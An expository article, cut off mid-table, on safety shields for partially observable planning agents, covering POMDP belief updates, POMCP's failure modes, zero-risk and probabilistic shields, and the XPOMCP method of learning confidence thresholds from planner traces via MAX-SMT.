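# Shielding an agent's risky actions with learned rules and confidence thresholds

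## Agents that must act on a belief about a hidden state

In automated planning, a shield restricts which actions an agent may take in its current situation. In *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023) built shields for agents that cannot see the full state of the world and so must act on probabilities. They derived the shields' rules from records of the agents' own decisions, and the rules set a minimum confidence for risky actions.

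In one test problem, a rover collects rocks. Suppose it has driven onto a rock that may be valuable or worthless, and the sensor readings it took on the way disagree. It can use a step to take another reading, or it can sample the rock now. Sampling is irreversible and brings a reward if the rock is valuable and a penalty if it is worthless. The right choice depends on the probability that the rock is valuable, which the rover has to work out from noisy evidence.

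### States, observations and beliefs

The usual model for these problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It came from operations research, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) set it out for an AI audience. A POMDP has sets of states, actions and observations. A transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends on nothing earlier than $s$. An observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ after $a$ has led to $s'$. A reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward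 of 10 that is 20 steps away is worth about 3.6 now. The agent should maximise the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

The agent never sees the state itself, but it can use its actions and observations to compute a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the world may be in. Kaelbling and colleagues considered a simpler summary, the single most probable state, and found it insufficient in general. In the rover example, the most probable state is "valuable" at both 55% and 95% confidence, but another reading looks far more useful at 55%. The full distribution is sufficient because, once the agent has the correct belief, further detail about its history adds no information about the current state. A policy, meaning a complete prescription for what to do, can therefore be a function from beliefs to actions.

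The model also does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Checking a rock and sampling it are both actions, with different effects on the state, the reward and the belief.

### Updating a belief: the tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrated this with the tiger problem, a very small POMDP. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a treasure. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side otherwise. After the agent opens either door, the problem resets with the tiger behind a random door. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) still uses the problem as a running example because it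 is simple, but notes that it lacks the meaningful dynamics of most robot tasks.

The new belief after action $a$ and observation $o$ follows from Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) splits this update into a prediction step and a correction step. The prediction step is the sum in the numerator, which applies the action's effects to the old belief. The correction step multiplies each state's probability by the chance of the observation in that state, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add to 1.

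An agent that has no idea where the tiger is starts with a belief of 0.5 in "left". It listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. The correction step gives 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for left and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for right. Dividing 0.425 by the total of 0.5 gives a new belief of 0.85 in "left". A second sound from the left raises it to 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225) ≈ 0.970, and a third raises it to about 0.9945.

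Each sound from the left multiplies the odds on "left" by 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, and each sound from the right divides them by the same amount. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so one contrary sound lowers the agent's belief from 0.970 to 0.85. A third matching sound adds only two and a half percentage points to the belief, but it cuts the chance of being wrong from 3% to just over 0.5%.

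The prediction step is easy to forget because it doesn't change the belief while the agent listens. When a door opens, the tiger moves to a random door, and the prediction step returns the belief to 0.5. Without this step, the agent would stay 97% sure of where the tiger was before it moved. Chattopadhayay and Halder report that an earlier version of their algorithm accidentally omitted it.

Another example from Kaelbling and colleagues uses both steps. A robot is in one of four cells in a row and recognises only the third, which is its goal. It starts out equally likely to be in cells 1, 2 and 4. Trying to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west, and if there is no room to move, it stays put. The robot moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10 for cell 1, 0.45 for cell 2 and 0.45 for cell 4. It moves east again and still does not see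 the goal, and the probability of cell 4 rises to 0.736. Not seeing the goal is informative because a robot in cell 2 would very probably have reached it by moving east.

### Rocksample

Smith and Simmons (2012) introduced the rover's problem, rocksample, in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*, which first appeared in 2004. They wanted a test that could grow to any size. The rover moves on a grid of $n \times n$ cells with $k$ rocks. It knows where it is and where the rocks are, but not which rocks are good. At the start, each rock is good or bad with equal probability. The rover can move in four directions, sample the rock in its cell, or check any rock from where it stands. Sampling a good rock earns 10 and turns the rock bad, while sampling a bad rock loses 10. Leaving the map on the right earns 10, and other moves earn nothing.

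A check returns "good" or "bad", and its reliability falls with distance. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) defines the probability of a correct reading as $(1+\eta)/2$, where $\eta = 2^{-d/d_0}$, $d$ is the distance to the rock and $d_0$ is the constant half-efficiency distance. The sensor is right 75% of the time at $d_0$ and 62.5% at twice that distance, and its accuracy approaches 50% far away. On the rock itself, $\eta$ is 1 and the reading is exact. In this version, a rover that samples a rock it is unsure about has skipped a check that would have removed the doubt and taken one step.

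Mazzi and colleagues describe a harsher variant on an 11 × 11 grid with 11 rocks. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and leaving by any edge other than the eastern one carries a penalty of 100. They also set the penalty for sampling a worthless rock at 100, which is ten times the standard figure and the same as the penalty for opening the tiger's door. *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs* (Meli, Castellini and Farinelli, 2024) returns to 10. The difference matters because how sure the rover should be before it samples depends directly on this penalty.

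*POMDPs for Autonomous Science Exploration* (2026) extends the benchmark with continuous readings from several sensors at once, on maps of up to 15 × 15 cells.

### Planning by simulation

Kaelbling and colleagues could compute an optimal policy for every possible belief in the tiger problem, but this is not feasible for larger problems. Finding an exact optimal policy is PSPACE-hard when the agent has a fixed number of steps, so in practice the computation quickly becomes too large as problems grow. Without a step limit, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. The number of states in Rocksample also grows fast. With 11 rocks that can each be good or bad and 121 possible rover positions, there are $2^{11} \times 121 = 247{,}808$ states. The version with 15 rocks on a 15 × 15 grid has more than 7 million.

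In Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning (POMCP), which Silver and Veness (2010) presented in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, the agent plans only from its current belief, acts once, and then plans again. This avoids computing the whole policy. POMCP needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward, so the probabilities $T$ and $O$ don't have to be written out.

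POMCP stores the belief as a collection of particles. Each particle is one guess at the full state, and the probability of a state is the share of particles that hold it. If 850 of 1,000 particles have the tiger on the left, the belief in "left" is 0.85. To update the belief after a real action and observation, POMCP draws a particle at random and runs it through the simulator with the same action. It keeps the resulting state as a new particle if the simulated observation matches the real one, and discards it otherwise. It repeats this until it has a full set. In the tiger problem, suppose the belief in "left" starts at 0.5 and the agent hears a sound from the left. POMCP keeps about 85% of the draws with the tiger on the left and 15% of those with it on the right, so the new belief in "left" is near 0.85, without an explicit Bayes' rule calculation. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating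 Interactive POMDPs* (2014) works through the same example with a slightly different filter, which weights the particles and then resamples them.

The choice of action comes from a search tree. Each node stands for a history, that is, a sequence of actions and observations that could follow from the present moment. A node stores how many simulations have passed through it and the average return they earned. One simulation goes like this:

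1. The algorithm draws a particle from the current belief and treats it as the true state.
2. Inside the tree it picks actions by a score (below), and the simulator supplies the next state, observation and reward.
3. When the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, the algorithm adds a node for it and plays on from there with a simple rule, such as random actions, until discounting has made further rewards negligible. With $\gamma = 0.95$ Silver and Veness stopped after about 90 steps.
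4. It then adds the total return to the average at every node along the path.

The score for action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$V(ha) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$

Here $V(ha)$ is the average return so far, $N(h)$ is the number of visits to the history, and $N(ha)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action there. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the exploration constant $c$ sets its size. After the simulations, the agent ignores the bonus and takes the action with the highest average return. It then receives a real observation, and the algorithm keeps the matching branch as the new tree and discards the rest.

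With one second of computation per move and some hints about which actions were promising, POMCP averaged a discounted reward of 20.0 on the 11-rock problem. The best offline solver reached 21.6 after about 1,000 seconds of preparation, and simulation with the same hints but without a tree reached only 8.7. Silver and Veness also proved that the estimated values converge to the optimal ones if the belief is correct, $c$ is suitable and the number of simulations goes to infinity. Even with a suitable $c$, a rover with one second per move does not meet these conditions, because its belief is not exactly correct and it can run only a limited number of simulations.

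### How the planner goes wrong

For example, a search might have visited a node 1,000 times, trying one action 900 times for an average return of 2 and another only 10 times for an average of −5. Ten tries are too few to rule out bad luck. With $c = 110$ the actions score about 12 and 86, so the search tries the second one again. With $c = 5$ they score about 2.4 and −0.8, so it keeps choosing the first. If the second action is the better one, the search may then finish without identifying it. Whether this happens depends on the luck of the early draws, so the same planner in the same situation can choose correctly in most runs and wrongly in a few.

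The constant should roughly match the spread of possible returns, and people set it by hand. Silver and Veness used the gap between the highest and lowest returns in trial runs. For the tiger problem, Mazzi and colleagues used 110, the distance from −100 to 10, and then lowered it to see the effect. They could count mistakes exactly because the optimal policy is available for comparison. The agent made no wrong decisions at 110, about 0.04% at 85, about 2% at 65 and nearly 24% at 40. In most of the errors at 65, the agent opened a door without listening at all. In a second problem, where a robot chooses its speed along a path with obstacles, they counted failed runs out of 100. There were none at the correct setting of 103, one at 90, nine at 70 and 31 at 50.

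The mild cases seem more worrying for methodical testing, because an error that occurs once in 2,500 decisions could easily go undetected in a few hundred trials.

Too few particles cause similar trouble, because a small sample gives a rough belief. If the true probability is 0.85, an estimate from 100 independent particles will typically be off by three or four percentage points, and one from 32,768 by about 0.2 of a point. Particles can also die out over a long run until none matches the true state. Silver and Veness countered this on their larger problems by adding altered copies of existing particles. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) point out in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* that an approximate belief may omit an unsafe state altogether, which makes it a safety problem.

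In rocksample the usual implementation favors promising actions from the start, which makes $c$ matter less, so Mazzi and colleagues cut the number of particles instead. They counted a sample as unsafe if the rover took it with less confidence than a learned rule required (about 0.8 in these cases). There were no unsafe samples with 32,768 or more particles, 15 with 16,384, 35 with 8,192, 135 with 4,096, and 237 with 2,048. The number of simulations fell along with the number of particles, as is normal in POMCP, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from a rough belief and how much from a shallow search.

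Even a well-tuned planner can take unwanted actions. Sheng and colleagues describe a robot on a slippery grid that earns 1,000 for reaching a flag and loses 5 for hitting an obstacle. In one run under ordinary POMCP, the robot drives into an obstacle on its way to the flag. With rewards like these, a detour adds little to the expected return that the planner maximises.

### Why nobody can read the policy beforehand

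Kaelbling and colleagues found that the optimal policy for the tiger problem, when the agent starts from complete uncertainty, is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and then open the opposite door. This policy is simple enough that anyone can check it before the agent acts and calculate that the agent will open a door at a confidence of 0.970.

POMCP offers nothing comparable to check. It chooses an action for a belief only when the agent reaches that belief and runs the search, and the agent could reach infinitely many beliefs. Even then, the explanation for the choice is a set of averages over thousands of random simulations. The reward function helps little because, as Mazzi and colleagues note, it is often impossible to evaluate how the rewards relate to the risk the agent takes. To find out how high the rover's confidence is when it samples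 a rock, an engineer has to let it run and keep a trace, a step-by-step record of the belief and the action chosen. Simulation can produce traces quickly. For the tiger problem, POMCP took an average of 158 seconds to complete 1,000 runs.

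## What a shield is and how strict it can be

A shield is a function from an agent's current situation to a set of permitted actions. The agent may choose any action in the set but no others. Depending on the design, the situation is a state, a belief or the whole history of the run.

In Sheng and colleagues' version of the slippery grid, a robot's move takes it one cell with probability 0.8 and overshoots by a second cell with probability 0.2. If there is an obstacle two cells to the east, moving east causes a collision one time in five. A shield for this cell might return "south" and "west" and leave out "east". The planner still chooses between south and west by expected reward.

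Bloem and colleagues proposed shielding in 2015 for reactive systems, such as controllers that respond continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) also connects it to supervisory control theory, an older field that studies how a high-level controller can disable some of a lower-level controller's actions.

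A shield usually has to look further ahead than the next step. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. It also keeps an open valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away before the valve could reopen. Between these limits, the learner can find which water level saves the most energy. The shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety, a property Alshiekh and colleagues call minimum interference.

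### Before the choice or after it

Alshiekh and colleagues describe shields that act either before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. On the grid, the robot can choose only south or west. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, checks the action the agent has chosen. If the robot picks east, the shield sends a different action to the motors. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then takes the first permitted one.

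Pre-shields and post-shields are almost interchangeable in theory. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) turns any post-shield into a pre-shield by listing the choices the post-shield would leave unchanged. Turning a pre-shield into a post-shield also requires a rule for what replaces a blocked choice.

The difference between pre-shields and post-shields matters more in practice. A post-shield works with an agent whose policy is already fixed, and the agent needs no information about the shield. A pre-shield needs an agent that can accept a list of forbidden actions, which only some learning algorithms support. During training, a post-shield can also cause the learning algorithm to credit rewards to the wrong action. Suppose the robot picks east, the shield substitutes south, and the algorithm credits the reward to east. The robot may then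 learn to prefer east. This does no harm while the shield is on, but switching it off later would be unsafe.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* compares the two arrangements, and pre-shields did better in its 2023 experiments. The pre-shielded agents had learned a near-optimal strategy within the shield's limits, while the post-shielded agents could have learned a strategy that conflicted with those limits. However, the pre-shielded agents also had the shield during training, whereas the post-shielded agents got it only afterwards. The result may therefore depend more on when the shield is introduced than on whether it acts before or after the agent chooses an action.

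A planner like POMCP has no training phase, so the natural option is to filter actions before the search. The shield removes forbidden actions at the root of the search tree, and the search spends its simulations on the rest. Sheng and colleagues also remove forbidden actions inside the simulations. Otherwise, the planner may assign a high value to a permitted action because of forbidden actions later in the simulation.

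### Penalties, constraints, alarms and advice

People also discourage the move east in ways that work differently from a shield, most commonly by adding a penalty to the reward. In Sheng and colleagues' grid, each step subtracts 1 from the reward and a collision subtracts 5, so the risk of moving east lowers the expected reward by 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as one extra step. A detour that adds two steps therefore lowers it more than the risk does. Raising the penalty to 100 makes detours of up to 20 extra steps worthwhile, but not longer ones. With any such penalty, the planner will still risk a collision when the alternative would lower the expected reward more. An agent that learns by trial and error also has to hit obstacles to find out about the penalty.

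A constraint inside the planner limits the total risk instead of adding a penalty for each risk. For example, it might require that the expected number of collisions per run stay below 0.1. A planner could satisfy this by moving east in slightly under half of its runs and taking no other risks. The limit applies to the average over a whole plan, whereas a shield allows or blocks each move in a given cell. Sheng and colleagues note that planners with cost constraints can't completely prevent actions that violate those constraints.

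A monitor that only raises an alarm does not change the agent's decision. If it warns that a robot is about to move east, the robot still moves east unless someone stops it.

Advice has the same weakness. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested something close to advice by giving some learning agents an extra input that listed the states they might be in, without blocking any action. The information helped, but nothing forced the agents to use it, and they still made unsafe choices.

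The word "shield" is also used for less strict components. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes one that takes the agent's policy and noisy sensor readings and returns a safer policy. If the robot would have moved east 60% of the time, such a component might cut this to 10%. The robot could still move east, so this is not a shield in the sense used here.

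### Shields that permit no risk

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) describes a very strict shield for agents that cannot see the state. The designer specifies goal states to reach and bad states to avoid. A belief is winning if some policy starting from it reaches a goal state with probability 1 and a bad state with probability 0. The winning beliefs form the winning region. The shield permits an action only if every belief it could lead to, whatever the agent observes next, is in this region.

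There are infinitely many beliefs, so computing the region looks hopeless. However, when the permitted risk is exactly zero, the probabilities drop out. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that a policy ends in disaster when it starts in state $s$. From belief $b$, the probability of disaster is

$$\sum_s b(s)\,p(s)$$

No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if $p(s) = 0$ for every state with nonzero probability in the belief, whether that probability is 0.5 or 0.001. The same reasoning applies to reaching the goal with certainty. The shield therefore needs only the set of these states, called the belief's support.

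The number of supports in a finite model can grow exponentially with the number of states. Junges and colleagues use a solver for logical formulas to find simple policies that win from some supports. They then treat those supports as additional goals and search again, so the region grows with each round. The method handled models with billions of supports. It can stop before finding the whole region, and the shield then blocks more than it needs to but remains safe. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) deals with the exponential growth in supports by assembling a shield from smaller connected ones.

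Ignoring probabilities makes the shield very cautious. Suppose the robot on the grid is in one of two neighbouring cells, and it can slip into the obstacle only from the nearer one. Sheng and colleagues' shield blocks the move east even if the probability of the nearer cell is only 1% and the chance of a collision is therefore 0.2%.

The tiger problem is worse because listening never changes the support. Hearing the tiger on the left makes "right" less likely but never impossible, so a shield that forbids any risk of meeting the tiger would permit only listening, even after twenty sounds from the same side. Zero risk is a workable standard when some observation can rule out the bad case completely. In standard rocksample, a check that the rover makes on the rock itself is exact, so after one good reading there, "worthless" is no longer possible and the shield permits sampling.

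A robot inside the winning region can also circle forever without reaching its flag. Junges and colleagues proved that it will reach the flag if it keeps trying every permitted action, for example by choosing with some randomness.

Carr and colleagues showed that a shield's guarantee can hold even when the model's transition probabilities are wrong. If the shield has both a goal to reach and states to avoid, the model must list exactly the transitions that are possible. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, the model may also include impossible transitions, as long as it omits no possible ones. For example, the guarantee still holds if the model gives a robot a 20% chance of overshooting when the true chance is 40%, but not if the robot can also slide sideways and the model leaves that out.

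The support must also include every state the agent could be in, and POMCP's particles can't ensure that. If a state has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 independent particles will miss it about 37% of the time.

### Shields that permit some risk

Many tasks have no riskless policy. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, designed shields for these tasks, assuming that the agent can see the state. For each action $a$ they compute $v(a)$, the lowest probability of disaster that the agent can still achieve after taking it. This is the risk if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Let $v^*$ be the lowest of these values among the available actions. Their shield permits $a$ if

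$$\delta\, v(a) \le v^*$$

The designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, at 0.5 it permits actions with up to twice the lowest risk, and at 0 it permits everything. This is a relative shield, since its limit depends on the risk of the other available actions. An absolute shield instead permits $a$ if $v(a) \le \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed limit such as 0.05.

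We can compare them in a cell where the robot can't avoid all risk. It can only move east, which hits an obstacle with probability 0.2, or south, which hits one with probability 0.8, and everything beyond is safe.

| Shield | Setting | Permits east (risk 0.2)? | Permits south (risk 0.8)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-risk | none | no | no |
| Relative | δ = 1 | yes | no |
| Relative | δ = 0.5 | yes | no |
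| Relative | δ = 0.2 | yes | yes |
| Absolute | λ = 0.1 | no | no |
| Absolute | λ = 0.3 | yes | no |

The zero-risk shield blocks every action available to the robot. The relative shield always permits at least the safest action, which is the main reason Jansen and colleagues chose it. But it sets no upper limit on risk, so it would permit the safest action even if that action had a risk of 0.9.

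When some action is completely safe, $v^*$ is 0, and the shield blocks every action with any risk unless $\delta$ is 0. The relative shield is therefore strictest when a completely safe action is available, and it allows more risk when every option is dangerous. Heck and colleagues also tested an additive version, which uses the difference between risks instead of their ratio.

An absolute limit is easier to explain to a safety engineer, and small changes to it can produce quite different behaviour. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package among buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would push it off course. When they limited the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps to 0, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings and kept slightly further from the walls than a drone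 without a shield.

### When the shield permits nothing

An absolute limit can block every action, as it does in the row of the table where $\lambda$ is 0.1. The robot still has to do something, so the design needs a fallback action. Koenighofer and colleagues mention using either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available.

A fixed fallback works if the system has a state where it can safely wait. The agent facing the tiger's doors can always listen, and a rover that is unsure about a rock can check it again or drive on. The robot in the example has no such option. Its safest action is to move east, which carries a risk of 0.2, so the shield permits twice its stated limit. Anyone who relies on the limit should know how often the shield uses the fallback.

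*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two kinds of shield. When at least one action meets an absolute risk limit, the shield enforces that limit. When no action meets the limit, it permits the action closest to it and any other whose risk is within a margin $\kappa$ of that action's risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a limit of 0.05 and a margin of 0.01 by default. With that margin, the robot in the example could go east but not south.

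Even a well-designed shield can leave an agent with no permitted action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) reports that a shield made a simulated taxiing aircraft safer but also left it stuck in such states. The paper concludes that shields can't avoid these states in general, even when the agent sees perfectly.

### What a risk limit assumes

Once a shield permits some risk, its decisions depend on the probabilities in its model. In Jansen and colleagues' main test, the agent played Pac-Man, and the shield estimated the risk of being caught from a model of how the ghosts move. The researchers built this model by watching ghosts in small mazes. If the ghosts later behave differently, the computed risks are wrong, and the errors grow the further ahead the shield looks.

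Looking ahead forever would be useless because, given unlimited time, the probability of being caught is often 1. Jansen and colleagues therefore considered only the next 10 steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of training games that Pac-Man won from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, which had four ghosts, Pac-Man won no games with or without the shield. The ghosts could take more than 10 steps to encircle Pac-Man, so by the time the shield detected the danger, it was too late to escape.

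*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* handles uncertain probabilities by replacing each with a range and judging every action by the worst case within it. This protects against estimation error as long as the true values lie inside the ranges. Someone still has to build the model, and according to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the expertise and effort this takes have kept shields out of ordinary practice. The tool presented in that paper includes ready-made models of small grid worlds.

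### Small risks that add up

The value $v(a)$ assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible after this action, but nothing enforces this. Suppose an absolute shield has a limit of 0.01, and at every step the robot can take a shortcut with a 1% risk of collision, with safe moves always available afterwards. Each shortcut passes the test, but after 100 of them the probability of at least one collision is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%.

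Koenighofer and colleagues accept this. The shield could instead track past risks and become stricter as they accumulate, but they object that it would then block actions because of dangers the agent had already escaped. Their objection seems reasonable for a drone that can go on to fly thousands of missions, but less so if the limit was supposed to apply to a whole mission.

Heck and colleagues found that a shield that keeps total risk within a limit must also block some policies that meet the limit. Suppose the robot enters one of two corridors with equal probability. In each, it can take a safe route or a shortcut that always ends in a collision, and the limit on total risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one corridor, whichever it is, meets the limit exactly. A policy that takes it in both collides every time, so the shield must block at least one of the shortcuts.

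When the robot chooses the shortcut in the first corridor, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the other corridor. Permitting both shortcuts lets some policies break the limit, but blocking either one interferes with a policy that would have stayed within it. Heck and colleagues proved that problems like this exist for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, where no shield can stop all the unsafe policies and leave all the safe ones alone, although a shield can do both when the limit is exactly 0.

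They then built shields that either keep the limit or leave safe policies alone, but not both. A pessimistic shield assumes that the robot would have been as reckless as possible on the paths it didn't take. It keeps the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the robot would have been as careful as possible on those paths. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and can't guarantee the limit.

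Their third design starts by permitting only the safest actions, then goes through a log of past choices. It also permits each logged choice if even the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. In the example, it permits whichever shortcut comes first in the log and refuses the other. The design keeps the guarantee and blocks less than the pessimistic shield, but it can need a very large log.

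### Permitting risk when the state is hidden

The probabilistic shields described so far assume that the agent knows its state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) extends them to agents that have only a belief about their state. Scarbro and Mangal argue that shields based on the support of this belief (the states it gives nonzero probability) are sound but can be too conservative to use.

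They start with a shield for an agent that sees everything, which assigns each state $s$ a set of permitted actions $\Omega(s)$. For each action they add up the belief in the states where this shield would permit it:

$$\phi_a(b) = \sum_{s:\ a \in \Omega(s)} b(s)$$

The new shield permits the action if this sum is at least a threshold $\beta$. The robot in the earlier example might believe with probability 0.99 that it is in the farther of the two neighbouring cells, from which moving east is safe. With $\beta = 0.95$, the shield would permit the move, but a zero-risk shield would block it.

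The belief depends on the sensors' accuracy, which engineers estimate from limited data. Scarbro and Mangal therefore give each error rate a range, which leads to a set of possible beliefs. The action has to pass the test under all of them. If the belief in the farther cell could be anywhere from 0.93 to 0.99, the shield blocks the move east.

The guarantee assumes that the model of the robot's movements is exact and that the true error rates lie within their ranges. The designer can make the second assumption as likely as desired by widening the ranges, but this makes the shield stricter. The threshold limits the chance of disaster only indirectly. With a $\beta$ of 0.95, the probability that a fully informed shield would have permitted the action is at least 95%. If that shield allows up to a 1% chance of leaving the safe states, the chance of staying in them for the next step is at least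 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. The rigorous version of the method worked only on smaller models. A version based on sampling handled larger ones, but without the same guarantee.

The designer has to choose $\beta$ here, whereas Mazzi and colleagues took their threshold from the planner's traces.

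## Extracting a rule from recorded decisions and turning it into a shield

Mazzi and colleagues call their method XPOMCP, short for "explainable POMCP". An expert writes a logical formula that describes when the agent should take an action, but leaves the numbers blank. A program then reads traces of the planner's decisions and fills in the numbers so that the formula matches as many of those decisions as possible. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli's *Policy Interpretation for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2020) introduced the method as a way to explain a planner, and the shield was added a year later.

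### Writing a template

A rule template is a formula with blanks. One example comes from a problem in which a robot chooses its speed along a fixed path of eight segments. Each segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, but the robot gets only noisy hints about which. Driving faster earns more reward but makes a collision more likely.

Three possibilities for each of eight segments make $3^8 = 6{,}561$ hidden states, and nobody wants to write a rule about 6,561 separate probabilities. The template language therefore lets the expert define functions of the belief. One of them adds up the probability of every state in which the current segment is clear. If we call the result $p_{\text{clear}}$, and the matching figure for a heavily obstructed segment $p_{\text{heavy}}$, a template for driving fast is

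$$\text{fast} \iff p_{\text{clear}} \ge x_1 \ \text{ or } \ p_{\text{heavy}} \le x_2, \qquad \text{where } x_1 \ge 0.9$$

The blanks are $x_1$ and $x_2$. The part after "where" holds requirements that the finished rule must meet whatever the traces contain.

The double arrow means that the robot should drive fast if and only if the condition holds. The expert can also use a one-way arrow, as Mazzi (2022) did in *Rule-Based Policy Interpretation and Shielding for Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning* for a rover that checks rocks from a distance. Several checks may be sensible at once, but the rover can make only one, so the template states when a check is acceptable without requiring it.

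An expert will seldom get the template right on the first try. Mazzi gives an example of a path with one very short stretch. The first template was the one above with a minimum of 0.8 for $x_1$, and the program returned $x_1 = 0.858$ and $x_2 = 0.004$. This rule fitted all but 6 of 370 decisions. Three of the six came from the short stretch, where the robot drove slowly even when it was 95.5% sure that the stretch was clear. The reward for speed is proportional to the length of the stretch, so driving faster there would have added little reward.

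Mazzi then excluded the short stretch and also let the robot drive fast when the segment had a fairly high probability of being clear and some probability of being only lightly obstructed. This left two exceptions. A further rule, for driving slowly, had 38 exceptions. In 35 of these the robot drove at medium speed instead, and in some of them its belief was almost uniform, so it had almost no information about what lay ahead. The template had exposed this behavior in the planner, and Mazzi advises designers who find the risk unacceptable to change the planner, for instance by giving it more particles.

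### Filling in the blanks

XPOMCP passes the template and the trace to Z3, a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT problem is a list of logical conditions, called clauses, that may contain arithmetic. One part of the solver treats each inequality as simply true or false and searches for a combination of these values that satisfies all the clauses. Another part checks the arithmetic. For example, if the combination makes both $x > 2$ and $x < 0$ true, the arithmetic part adds a clause that forbids the pair, and the search continues.

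An ordinary SMT problem has no solution if even one clause must fail, and real traces nearly always contain decisions that no choice of numbers can match. XPOMCP therefore uses a variant called MAX-SMT, in which the solver must satisfy every hard clause and as many soft clauses as it can. The expert's "where" requirements are hard clauses, as is the condition that every blank standing for a probability lies between 0 and 1. The soft clauses come from the recorded decisions.

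Take the simplest template for the rover, "sample the rock if and only if the confidence that it is valuable is at least $u$". Let $p_t$ be the confidence at step $t$ of the trace. Each step at which the rover could have sampled adds one clause:

$$(p_t \ge u) \lor d_t \quad \text{if the rover sampled}$$

$$(p_t < u) \lor d_t \quad \text{if it did not}$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or". The value of $p_t$ comes from the trace, so the only unknowns are $u$ and $d_t$. The dummy variable $d_t$ is either true or false and represents nothing in the rover's world. Setting it to true satisfies the clause for any value of $u$, which makes the decision an exception. The solver looks for the $u$ that minimizes the number of exceptions, $\sum_t d_t$.

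If the template has rules for several actions, every step adds a clause for each of them. The number of dummy variables then grows in proportion to the length of the trace, while the number of blanks stays small. MAX-SMT is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. These instances are fairly easy because many steps have nearly the same belief, and Z3 can discard the redundant ones. Analysing 1,000 runs of the tiger problem took less than 15 seconds, and analysing 3,500 decisions about speed took about 70 seconds.

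### A small case by hand

Suppose a trace contains six decisions. The rover sampled at confidences of 0.97, 0.95, 0.88 and, wrongly, 0.55. It declined to sample at 0.70 and 0.60. We can find the best threshold by counting how many decisions each value of $u$ contradicts.

| Threshold $u$ | Contradicted decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.55 | declining at 0.60 and 0.70 | 2 |
| above 0.55, up to 0.60 | sampling at 0.55; declining at 0.60 and 0.70 | 3 |
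| above 0.60, up to 0.70 | sampling at 0.55; declining at 0.70 | 2 |
| above 0.70, up to 0.88 | sampling at 0.55 | 1 |
| above 0.88, up to 0.95 | sampling at 0.55 and 0.88 | 2 |
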